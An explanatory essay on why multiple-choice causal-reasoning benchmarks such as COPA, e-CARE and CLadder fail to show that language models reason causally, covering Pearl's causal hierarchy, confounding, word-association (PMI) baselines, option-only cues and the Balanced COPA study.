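# Why multiple-choice causal-reasoning benchmarks fail to show that language models reason causally

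## Causal reasoning and the tests that offer fixed answers

The Choice of Plausible Alternatives, or COPA, tests computer programs on causal reasoning about everyday events. One question states that a man broke his toe and asks for the cause, offering two answers: he got a hole in his sock, or he dropped a hammer on his foot. The program scores a point for choosing the hammer. On the test's official web page, *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, Andrew S. Gordon presents it as a tool for measuring progress in commonsense causal reasoning.

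People usually take a right answer as a sign that the program has done something like what a human reader does. According to *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012), someone who reads that a man lost his balance on a ladder imagines what may have led up to it and what probably came next. This imagining is hard to grade automatically, so COPA instead offers a choice between two sentences, which its designers hoped would "serve as a proxy for the complex, generative imagination of readers".

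Researchers now put questions of this kind to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They treat the percentage of right answers as a measure of how well a model reasons about cause and effect. In *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 39 datasets and tasks and argued that a model could probably solve many of them by recalling facts. Judging that criticism requires a fairly exact idea of what causal reasoning is.

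### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls the "ladder of causation". His note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives typical questions for each level.

Questions of association are about which things tend to occur together. Customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss too, and a shop can see this in its sales records without knowing why. Associations are written using P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases in which x occurs.

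Intervention questions are about what would happen if someone acted, such as how much a shop would sell if it doubled its prices. Old sales records cannot settle this, because customers may respond to the new prices in ways that past customers had no reason to. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets x from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined x.

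Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. The notation is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred had x occurred, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses a pair of dice to distinguish seeing from doing. A player rolls both dice and records their sum and their difference. Anyone who sees a sum of 2 knows that both dice show 1, so the difference is 0. If the player cheats and records the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 in one roll out of six, the same as when the player records the sum honestly. So P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) is 1, while P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) is 1/6.

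The same paper proves that this gap is general. Its Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that, for almost any system of causes, complete information at one level leaves some questions at higher levels open. "Almost any" means that a system drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power would settle those questions.

### Causal graphs

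Inferring an action's effect from correlations requires assumptions about which variables affect which. Researchers usually write these assumptions as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Most of the difficulty already appears in graphs of three variables.

In the pattern X ← Z → Y, Z is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together even if neither causes the other. For example, a cold snap raises both heating bills and the number of people who slip on ice, so bills and falls go up together. The link vanishes among days with the same temperature.

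The pattern X → Z → Y is a chain. Rain wets the road, and the wet road lengthens braking distances. As before, X and Y are correlated, and the correlation disappears when we compare only equally wet roads. The difference is that stopping the rain would shorten braking distances, whereas cutting heating bills would not prevent falls.

In a collider, the arrows point inward, X → Z ← Y. For example, two dice determine a sum, and one die gives no information about the other. But among rolls that add up to 7, seeing one die reveals the other. Looking only at cases with the same Z therefore creates a link between X and Y.

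Observational data alone often cannot show which causal graph is correct. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models, one with the chain X → Z → Y and one with the reverse chain, Y → Z → X. Each combination of values has the same probability in both models, so no amount of observation can favour either. But setting X changes the probability of Y only in the first model.

### A drug that looks harmful and helps

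Suppose 1,000 patients have the same disease, half of them severely. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Among mild cases the rates are 90% and 80%.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Of these, recovered | 200 (50%) | 90 (90%) | 290 (58%) |
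| Did not take it | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Of these, recovered | 40 (40%) | 320 (80%) | 360 (72%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in each group, but the right-hand column shows 58% recovering with it and 72% without. Severity is a confounder because it leads doctors to prescribe the drug and also makes patients less likely to recover. Most of the people who took the drug therefore had a worse chance of recovery to begin with.

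An observer who asks about association weights each group by its share among those who took the drug:

P(recovery | drug) = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

A health official who wants to know what would happen if everyone took it must weight each group by its share among all patients:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

Giving the drug to no one yields 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. In general, for a confounder Z, P(y | do(x)) equals the sum over z of P(y | x, z) P(z), whereas the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) uses P(z | x) instead of P(z). Applying the formula for P(y | do(x)) here assumes that severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery, which the table cannot confirm. Causal inference always requires assumptions beyond those needed to analyze association, as the overview *Causal Inference* (2025) states.

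A harmful treatment can also look helpful in observational data. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if everyone had to take the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one took it. The doctors prescribe it mainly to patients whose natural resistance to the disease lets them benefit.

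Answering counterfactual questions also requires a structural causal model, which consists of a causal graph, a rule that determines each variable from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model, and a probability distribution over those background factors. In the drug example, let each patient have a hidden random number between 0 and 1, and let the patient recover if that number is below the recovery rate for their severity and treatment. To model an intervention, one replaces the rule by which doctors prescribe with a constant such as "drug: yes" and leaves every other rule unchanged.

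Under the rule above, a severe patient who took the drug and failed to recover would not have recovered without it either, because the patient's number was at least 0.5 and therefore above 0.4. But the table fits equally well with a different rule, under which untreated severe patients recover when their number is 0.6 or higher, which is still 40% of them. Under this rule the drug saves some people and harms others, and four in five of the severe patients who failed to recover on it (numbers from 0.5 up) would have recovered without it. The two rules give the same recovery rates, observed and experimental, but the probability that such a patient would have recovered without the drug is 0% under the first and 80% under the second. No trial can distinguish the rules, because no trial shows the same patient both with and without the drug.

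### Causal knowledge and causal reasoning

Causal knowledge is a store of facts about what causes what. Most people have read or heard that smoking causes cancer, so they can say so without working anything out. Nobody can answer the question about the 1,000 patients from memory, because the patients are invented and the answer depends on the numbers. Causal reasoning is working out, from a causal structure and evidence, what an action would change or what would have happened otherwise, and it has to work in unfamiliar cases too.

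A question's level on the ladder of causation does not show how someone arrived at the answer. For example, "Will an aspirin cure my headache?" is a question about intervention, yet nearly everyone answers it from memory.

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, draw a similar distinction for language models, based on the contrast in psychology between fast and slow thinking. They define level-1 causal reasoning as retrieving causal knowledge from the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and from the text it is given. It is quick and suits simple cases. Level-2 reasoning uses the same knowledge and text to deduce causal knowledge, including knowledge that is new to the model, and is typically slow. They do not consider level 2 better for every purpose, and ideally a model would switch between the two.

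Level-1 reasoning, in their terms, is mostly the use of causal knowledge. It also covers finding a cause that the passage itself states, which is closer to reading comprehension. Their study is narrower than their definitions. It includes only qualitative questions with a single cause and a single effect, so it excludes problems like the drug example, which is a clear case of level 2. From this study, they argue that the models they tested remain at level 1. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality for Large Language Models*, report the same view, using the nickname "causal parrots" for models that recite causal facts without reasoning about them. A test can support or undermine these claims about models only if recall and reasoning would lead to different scores on it.

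Yang and colleagues treat knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for causal reasoning. The drug example supports this view, since only someone who knows a little about medicine would think to ask how ill the patients were before they got the drug.

### Four kinds of fixed answer

A forced-choice question requires the model to choose its answer from a fixed list. An open-ended question has no list, so the model might explain in its own words what could have broken the man's toe, or give a number or a graph. Causal benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models, use several kinds of forced-choice questions.

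Each COPA question asks for a choice between two possible causes or two possible effects. Half of the 1,000 questions form a development set, for building systems, and the other half form a test set. In the ladder question, the possible effects are that the man fell off and that he climbed up. Both could happen, and the premise strictly implies neither, so the task is to pick the more plausible one. Two human raters disagreed on 26 of the original items, which the designers replaced. Gordon and colleagues put human performance at 99%. The chance level, which is the average score from random guessing, is 50%.

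*e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test in the same format, with 21,324 questions, of which 4,264 form the test set. In one, Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it over a fire, and the model must choose whether the effect is that his fingers feel burnt immediately or that the block stays the same. Annotators started from a general statement, in this case that copper conducts heat well, wrote a cause and an effect that it explains, and then added a wrong alternative as close to the right one as they could make it. Random guessing scores 50.1%, and people scored 92% on a sample of 200 questions. The dataset also includes the explanations, which models must write in a separate, open-ended task.

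Another type of question names two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asks which causes the other. The usual source is the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of about a hundred. The model judges each pair separately, and since there are two possible answers, chance level is again 50%.

A similar type of test asks only whether a causal relation exists. Yang and colleagues reproduce an item about a woman who was suspended from her job at a food plant and returned minutes later with a gun, killing two women and injuring a third co-worker. The item asks whether there is a causal relationship between "suspended" and "injuring", and the expected answer is yes. Collections of this type are often small. Du and colleagues give the size of Causal-TimeBank, which marks causal links in news text, as 318. Random guessing would again score 50%, but if four pairs in five had no causal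 link, a model that always answered "no" would score 80%.

*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 126,334 items, puts both the direction format and the relation format on a "Rung 0", below the three levels of Pearl's ladder. These questions ask only for the causal arrow, which a model can supply without working out what any action would change, even though the claim that altitude affects temperature implies something about what would happen if one climbed.

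The remaining kind of test does reach the upper levels. CLadder has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions on association, intervention and counterfactuals, each built from a formal causal model. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes each item as a combination of a causal graph of two-valued variables, a query, a program that computes the correct answer, and a template that turns these into a short story. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the question states everything a solver needs, including the graph and the numbers. The drug example could easily be put in this form by following the story and the percentages with the question, "If every patient took the drug, would more recover than if none did?" The correct answer is yes. A model would get this wrong by comparing 58% with 72%, but it would get it right either by working out 70% and 60% or by ignoring the numbers and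 assuming that drugs help.

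## What a correct choice can and cannot prove

People who treat a high score on COPA as evidence of causal reasoning rely on an argument that they seldom write out:

1. The questions call for causal reasoning, so a model that reasons causally will pick the right options.
2. Nothing else would lead a model to the right options often enough to earn a high score.
3. The model earned a high score.
4. Therefore the model reasons causally.

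Suppose a model answers 450 of COPA's 500 test questions correctly. Someone choosing by coin toss would average 250 and rarely score above 280, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The model would probably also score within about three points of 90% on new questions of the same kind. That prediction depends on conditions set out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025). The questions must be independent of the model, so nobody may have trained it on them, and they must be a large enough random sample.

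Most of the questions call for causal reasoning, but some don't. Yang and colleagues found that one supposedly causal collection tests the meaning of verbs, with items such as "Ed remained to be convinced. Was Ed convinced?" They also quote an e-CARE question that asks for the effect of a man analyzing the composition of the soil. The options are that he discovered many different elements and that "He did it", a choice they consider difficult even for a person. Test designers can delete such items and keep the rest.

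The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that nothing other than causal reasoning would lead to the right options. Without that claim, the argument is like concluding from a wet road that it rained, when a street-cleaning truck may have passed. The claim is hard to establish because it covers every other method of answering, including methods nobody has thought of.

Freiesleben and Zezulka state the general rule that a benchmark score supports a substantial conclusion only together with further assumptions. Following the measurement theorist Kane, they compare the inference from score to conclusion to a bridge, which can collapse if one span fails. They advise researchers to state the intended conclusion, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Many people who build benchmarks skip this work. *The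 Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, of which slightly fewer than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured the intended ability.

Papers that cite a benchmark can claim more than its designers did, even when the designers were careful. CLadder's designers wrote that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality". *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that later papers made much stronger claims based on CLadder scores. It argues that anyone who infers causal reasoning from such a score must first rule out that the model relied on superficial patterns.

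### The Oxford review's case against multiple choice

Yang and colleagues argue that good performance on forced-choice tests is not enough to show causal reasoning, partly because the tests offer so few options, sometimes only "cause" and "effect". COPA's question about the broken toe, for example, includes the dropped hammer as an option, so a right answer cannot show whether the model would have thought of a falling object, or any other way to break a toe, on its own.

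They also argue that a model can choose an option by its similarity to the question. Language models represent text as long lists of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists, so a program could choose the option whose list is closest to the question's. This would often work, because sentences about causes and effects tend to share a topic. But similarity has no direction, and it cannot distinguish a cause from an effect or from something that merely happens in the same setting.

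Their third complaint is that a model forced to select an answer will tend to assume a causal relationship whether or not one exists, so the test cannot show whether the model can tell causation from correlation. This applies most clearly to questions that offer only "cause" and "effect". It applies less well to yes-or-no questions about whether a relation exists, where the model can answer "no", and to COPA, which asks only which option is more plausible.

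The review argues about what models could do, but it tested no models and cites only indirect experimental evidence. For example, it cites a finding that performance dropped when researchers replaced "cats" with the vaguer "pets" in questions about feeding an animal. The drop suggests that the models relied on particular words, but it doesn't show how much of any given score came from doing so. *CausalFlip* (2026) repeats the review's objection, arguing that models can often reach high scores on traditional reasoning benchmarks by exploiting correlations in meaning.

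Yang and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark should be open-ended. This is one of four criteria they propose, not all of which they consider strictly necessary.

### Choosing requires only a ranking

The worry about similarity is one case of a more general problem. Let s(q, a) be any number that a model's internal workings attach to option a for question q. The model answers correctly whenever

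s(q, true option) > s(q, false option)

and its accuracy is the proportion of questions for which this holds. Nothing in the formula requires s to represent causation. It could measure how plausible the option is as a cause, how often its words appear near those of the question, or how natural the sentence sounds. The size of the gap does not matter either, so a model that barely prefers the hammer gets the same point as one that finds the sock absurd.

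Researchers sometimes use this ranking directly, comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each sentence instead of prompting it for an answer. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) treats the two methods as measuring different things and suggests that the probabilities are closer to a model's underlying competence. With either method, the result on a two-option question is a preference for one sentence over the other.

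Many current models write out their reasoning before they choose, but a grader who records only the chosen option ignores this additional evidence. The written steps would not prove causal reasoning either, since *CausalFlip* argues that they may also follow familiar patterns of meaning.

A model can rank the options well even if each cue it uses is mediocre. Suppose three independent cues each favour the right option 80% of the time. A model that goes with the majority will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). Real cues overlap, so the gain would usually be smaller, but a single cue doesn't have to account for the model's whole score.

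Adding options makes it harder to find the right answer from a cue alone, but doesn't prevent it. In a standard statistical model of such choices, where the scores of right and wrong options follow bell curves of equal width, a cue that picks the right answer from two options 80% of the time picks it from ten about 40% of the time, which is four times the chance rate.

### How far a high score should move an observer

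How much a score proves depends on how often a model without the ability would reach it. Take an observer who thinks it equally likely that a model reasons causally and that it uses shortcuts, and suppose that 90% of causal reasoners would reach the model's score. If 80% of shortcut users would reach it too, Bayes' theorem gives

P(reasons causally | high score) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

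The observer has learned almost nothing. If only 5% of models that use shortcuts would reach the score, the same calculation gives 95%. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

| | Test that shortcuts usually pass | Test that shortcuts rarely pass |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoners who reach the score | 90% | 90% |
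| Shortcut users who reach the score | 80% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 18 |
| Belief in reasoning after a high score, starting from 50% | 53% | 95% |
| Belief in reasoning after a high score, starting from 20% | 22% | 82% |
| Belief in reasoning after a low score, starting from 50% | 33% | 10% |

Making the questions clearer for causal reasoners would barely improve the weaker test, because belief would rise only to 56% even if every causal reasoner reached the score. Ten independent tests like it would together raise belief from 50% to 76%, but if one shortcut works on all of them, the last nine add very little.

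A high score on the weaker test is still slight evidence that the model has the ability. A low score is some evidence against it, although a model may fail for reasons unrelated to causation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the prompt's format and limits on the output as such reasons, and concludes that passing a single test does not establish a capacity and that failing one does not disprove it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares this with a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails because of anxiety.

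The percentages for causal reasoners and shortcut users are invented, and the calculation allows only two kinds of model. A real model might reason causally about some questions and use shortcuts on others. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) warns against accepting a hypothesis because it beats one rival when other rivals remain. In an example Mayo discusses, a single white swan strongly favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", yet it barely tests the 90% figure.

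Comparing a benchmark score only with the chance level makes the same mistake. The 450 correct answers refute the hypothesis that the model was guessing, but a model that uses shortcuts isn't guessing either. Mayo requires that a claim would probably have failed the test if it were false. If 80% of models that use shortcuts would pass, the claim that a model reasons causally has not met that standard.

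### The rival explanations

Whether a model that uses shortcuts would do well on a particular test depends on which shortcuts the test allows, and has to be checked empirically. On questions like COPA's, a model might choose the option whose words usually appear with those in the question. It might also use cues in the options alone, such as a difference in style between true and false answers. When asked which of two familiar things causes the other, a model can recall the answer as a causal fact it has learned. On questions that a program generates from templates, it can learn regularities in the templates. Contamination can help with any of these formats, because a model that has seen the test items, or others from the same generator, may remember the answers or the patterns behind them.

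Some unintended clues are easier to remove than others. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. Its example is a program that must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so the background is a helpful but unintended clue. If only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature, that correlation would come from how the photographs were collected.

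Word association and causal knowledge often favor the same answer because events such as dropping a hammer and breaking a toe go together outside the test as well. Better editing will not remove that link, so designers would have to choose cases in which word association points to the wrong answer or to none. More careful construction could in principle eliminate other cues, such as stylistic differences between options and regularities in templates.

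### Other tests of behaviour

A defender of forced-choice tests could reply that every test of behaviour has this gap. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Block imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Each time someone types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any hour-long conversation test, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If this gap discredits COPA, it seems to discredit exams and interviews too.

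The gap exists everywhere, but its size varies enormously. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of ten words, so nobody could build Block's machine, and someone who passes a long and varied interview is almost certainly not using a stored list of answers. By contrast, all the answers to COPA's test questions fit in 500 binary digits, less than an ordinary sentence of text takes up.

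We also interpret people's test scores using what we already know about people. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that tests designed for humans justify conclusions only given plausible assumptions about the mechanisms behind human performance. Nobody has learned which words go together by reading billions of sentences, so a person who picks the hammer has probably imagined it falling. A language model has been trained in just that way, so we can't use people's 99% score on COPA to interpret a high score by a model.

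Research on animals shows that further behavioural tests can help distinguish between explanations of a correct answer. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) describe Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from people around him. When Hans could not see the questioner's face, he could no longer answer. This test kept the arithmetic the same but removed the cue, so it could distinguish calculating from reading cues, which his earlier correct answers could not.

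They also describe the opposite mistake. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects, because the dogs did badly when an experimenter hid a reward using a movable container. Later work found that the container had distracted them, and other measures now suggest that dogs can do this.

Block holds that no amount of behaviour could be enough to prove intelligence, because intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. The case against forced-choice scores holds either way, because they record only a tiny part of a model's behaviour.

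### When a shortcut is good enough

Another reply, which has some merit, is that a good enough shortcut is causal reasoning. A model need not think as people do, and Block agrees that Martians who behaved just like us would be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently. If a method gave the right answer to every causal question, familiar or not, we would need a reason to call it a shortcut.

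A high score shows only that the model's method was good enough for one set of questions. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that many different internal organizations can produce the same benchmark statistics. Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games would look the same if he were a genius, but he would not know what to play if one of the grandmasters left.

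The drug example from the previous section shows how methods that do equally well on one question can give different answers to another. In the original version, the drug helps, so the right answer to "If every patient took the drug, would more recover than if none did?" is yes. Exchanging the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients within each group makes the drug harmful in every group. Recovery would then be 60% if everyone took it and 70% if no one did, so the right answer is no.

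| Method | Drug helps (answer: yes) | Drug harms (answer: no) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each group by its share of all patients | yes | yes → no |
| Assume that drugs help | yes | yes |
| Compare the overall recovery rates | no | no |

The arrow marks the only answer that changes from one version to the other. Weighting the groups gives the right answer in both versions, while each of the other methods is right in only one. On a test containing only the second version, comparing the overall rates (48% with the drug and 82% without) would score as well as proper reasoning.

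*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a similar case in BERT, an earlier language model, which judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by checking whether the second was made of words from the first. This rule often gives the right answer, but it would accept "the cat chased the dog" as following from "the dog chased the cat". The paper argues that such rules of thumb do not explain performance that would hold up under changed conditions.

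Even someone who thinks that only behaviour matters needs to test a wider range of it. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends an approach that requires no claim about what exists inside a model. On this view, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its relations to many narrower tasks and to other abilities such as working memory, so no single task can stand for it. A model that reasons causally should do well on the tasks that a theory of causal reasoning links together, including ones where it has to produce the answer itself.

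## Choosing the right option from word statistics

COPA's designers expected programs to try word association and wrote the questions to guard against it. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (Roemmele and Gordon, 2024) explains that question writers had to include a wrong option that was related to the premise in topic or time but had no obvious causal link to it. The hole in the sock fits this rule, since socks and toes often appear in the same sentence. Programs that did little more than count words still beat guessing from the start, and by 2017 the best of them answered about seven questions in ten correctly.

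### Pointwise mutual information

Most of these programs used pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by coincidence:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x) is the share of passages that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. PMI is zero when the words occur independently, positive when they appear together more often than they would if independent, and negative when they appear together less often.

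Suppose that in a collection of a million short passages, "toe" appears in 1,000, "broke" in 10,000, "hammer" in 2,000 and "sock" in 5,000. These counts and those below are invented. If "toe" and "hammer" occurred independently, they would appear together in 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 passages on average. If they actually appear together in 20, that is 10 times as many, so their PMI is log₂ 10, or about 3.3.

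| Pair | Passages with both | Expected by coincidence | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| toe, hammer | 20 | 2 | 3.3 |
| broke, hammer | 60 | 20 | 1.6 |
| toe, sock | 30 | 5 | 2.6 |
| broke, sock | 25 | 50 | −1.0 |

"Toe" occurs with "sock" more often than with "hammer", but the formula corrects for "sock" being the more common word. The hammer option averages 2.5 and the sock option 0.8, so the program picks the hammer. A real program would also use "foot", "hole" and the other content words, but no number in the calculation represents weight, falling or injury.

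*UTDHLT* (Goodwin, Rink and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that chose answers by looking for the most strongly associated pair of phrases. In one question, a girl wanted to wear earrings, and the possible effects were that she got her ears pierced or that she got a tattoo. "Wear earrings" and "pierced ears" scored −10.9, against −12.8 for "wear earrings" and "tattoo", so the program chose the piercing. Both scores are negative because of how the program estimated the probabilities, and only the comparison matters.

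Swapping x and y leaves the PMI formula unchanged, so a hammer gets the same score as a cause of a broken toe and as an effect of one. For example, an item about a man's broken toe might have the options "He dropped a hammer on his foot" and "A doctor bandaged his foot". If one version of the item asks for the cause and another asks for the effect, PMI scores the same option higher both times, so it gets exactly one version right. The original COPA rarely exposes this weakness, because the wrong option is seldom an answer to the opposite question.

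One partial remedy is to count only the passages in which x comes before y, on the theory that people tell events in the order they happened. In *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories*, Gordon, Bejan and Sagae (2011) got their best results from word co-occurrence in stories posted on blogs. But word order is only a rough guide to the order of events. *Commonsense Causal Reasoning between Short Texts* (Luo, Sha and colleagues, 2016) quotes a sentence about someone in sorrow after the loss of his mother, which mentions the effect before the cause.

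Luo and colleagues instead searched about ten terabytes of web pages for 53 phrases that signal causation, such as "leads to" and "because", and recorded which words appeared on the cause side and which on the effect side. The resulting network, CausalNet, holds about 63 million distinct word pairs. On 894 word pairs from another dataset, in which people had marked one word as the cause of the other, CausalNet matched the marked direction 80% of the time. Counting can therefore also supply the direction of a causal link, provided writers state it often enough in the text being counted.

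### What counting scored on COPA

| Method | Text | Score on the 500 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| PMI between words | 16 GB of books | 58.8% |
| PMI between two-word phrases | 8.4 million news documents | 61.8% |
| The same, with three further measures | the same news documents | 63.4% |
| PMI between words | 10.4 million personal stories | 65.4% |
| CausalNet | 10 TB of web pages | 70.2% |

The highest score from word statistics listed in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues, 2019) is 71.4%, from a 2017 system by Sasaki and colleagues. COPA has only 500 questions, so small gaps between systems could be due to chance. Gordon and colleagues found that systems trained on stories scored higher than those trained on news, but the difference was not statistically significant. They attributed it to the stories' subject matter, which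 resembles COPA's.

In 2012, Gordon and colleagues pointed out that these systems scored much closer to chance than to people, and they doubted that large text collections held the information needed to answer the questions. The same scores show why a language model should be compared with word-count methods as well as with chance, since a model that gets 70% on COPA is 20 points above chance but no better than a table of word counts.

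### Cues in the options alone

PMI needs both the premise and the options. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues investigated whether the options alone gave the answer away, using three measures from earlier work on a test of argument comprehension. Each applies to a token, which is a word or a piece of one:

- Applicability is the number of items in which the token appears in one option but not in the other.
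- Productivity is the proportion of those items in which the option with the token is the right one.
- Coverage is applicability divided by the total number of items.

In COPA's 500 development items, the word "a" had the highest coverage. It appeared in only one option in 106 items, a coverage of 21.2%, and that option was right in 61 of them, a productivity of 57.5%. The productivity of "the" was only 38.8%, so when "the" appeared in only one option, a model that chose the other option would be right 61.2% of the time.

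No single word helps a model much. A model that chose the option with "a" whenever only one option contained it, and guessed otherwise, would on average answer about 258 of 500 questions correctly, or 51.6%. The imbalance could also be due to chance, since 106 coin tosses give 61 or more heads about 7% of the time, and anyone who checks hundreds of words will find some that seem predictive.

Stronger evidence comes from a partial-input test, which removes a necessary part of each item. The team deleted the premises and trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on the options alone. Nobody can say what caused an event without knowing the event, so the model should have scored about 50%. It averaged 59.6% over three training runs, or about 298 right answers, which random guessing would almost never reach. The model had not trained on these questions, so the cues also worked outside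 the development set.

The team attributed this result to unbalanced tokens. That is plausible, but RoBERTa might also have learned that right options tend to describe more ordinary events, and this kind of test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

They then labeled a test question "easy" if the options-only model got it right in all three runs, and "hard" otherwise. This gave 190 easy questions and 310 hard ones. BERT trained on complete items, premise included, scored 83.9% on the easy questions and 71.9% on the hard ones. This 12-point gap is their main evidence that BERT used cues in the options.

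Some of the gap probably has another cause, because the Sasaki system, which did not learn from COPA's items, also did better on the easy questions (75.3%) than on the hard ones (69.0%). The easy set may contain more questions that are easy in the usual sense.

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues also wrote that BERT's improvement over earlier methods came almost entirely from the easy questions, but their numbers do not quite support this. BERT beat the Sasaki system by 8.6 points on the easy questions and 2.9 on the hard ones. That is about 16 extra right answers on the easy set and 9 on the larger hard set, so roughly a third of the improvement came from the hard questions. If BERT had done no better on the easy questions than on the hard ones, its overall score would have been 71.9% instead of 76.5%, so cues in the options perhaps added about five points.

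### Balanced COPA

A second version of every development item makes such cues useless. It keeps the same options but changes the premise so that the wrong option becomes right. In the toe question, the new premise is that the man hid his feet, and the more plausible cause is now the hole in his sock. Each option is right in one version and wrong in the other, so no feature of an option by itself, whether a word, its length or its style, can predict the answer.

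Five fluent English speakers wrote the 500 mirrored items, which together with the originals make up Balanced COPA. As a quality check, crowdworkers answered a sample of 100 items from each set. Their majority answer was correct for every original item and for 97% of the balanced ones. Some mirrored items differ from their originals by a single word. The correct effect of "I received someone's package in the mail" is that the narrator took it to the post office, whereas the correct effect of "I received a package in the mail" is that the package aroused the narrator's curiosity.

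Balanced COPA is a training set. The team trained BERT and RoBERTa on it and tested them on the same 500 questions as before.

| Model | Training items | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 500 original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | 1,000 balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| BERT | 500 balanced | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| RoBERTa | 500 original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
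| RoBERTa | 1,000 balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| RoBERTa | 500 balanced | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |

This result is evidence against the simplest shortcut explanation, that BERT relies entirely on cues in the options. If it did, its accuracy should have fallen to chance without them, as it did on the argument-comprehension test. Instead, its accuracy on COPA fell two points overall, and its advantage on the easy questions disappeared. The team concluded that BERT exploits cues when they are available but can learn the task to some degree without them.

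RoBERTa depended on the cues even less. Its gap between easy and hard questions was 6.3 points with the original training set, about half of BERT's, and its overall score rose slightly after balanced training. The paper's abstract says RoBERTa does not appear to rely on superficial cues, but the detailed analysis mentions "some reliance".

The rows with 500 balanced items show that the gains on hard questions came mostly from doubling the training data. With equal numbers of items, balancing raised BERT's score on the hard questions from 71.9% to 72.8% and RoBERTa's from 85.3% to 85.4%, both well within the variation between runs. The comparison is slightly unfair to balancing, because mirrored items repeat their options, so the model sees fewer different sentences.

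### Association between premise and option

Balancing removes cues in the options alone, but not associations between the premise and the options. "Toe" and "broke" still go with "hammer", and "feet" goes with "sock", so a program that counts how often words occur together could get both versions of the toe question right. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues say that COPA "can be largely solved with associative reasoning". For example, BERT had learned in its general training to predict whether one sentence would follow another, and they found that choosing the option with the higher prediction scored 66.4% without any training on COPA.

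Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, tested how well a model could choose answers by association by scrambling the words inside each option. In one item, a host cancels a party, and the correct cause, "She was certain she had the flu," became "She had was she the certain flu." RoBERTa still averaged 78% accuracy.

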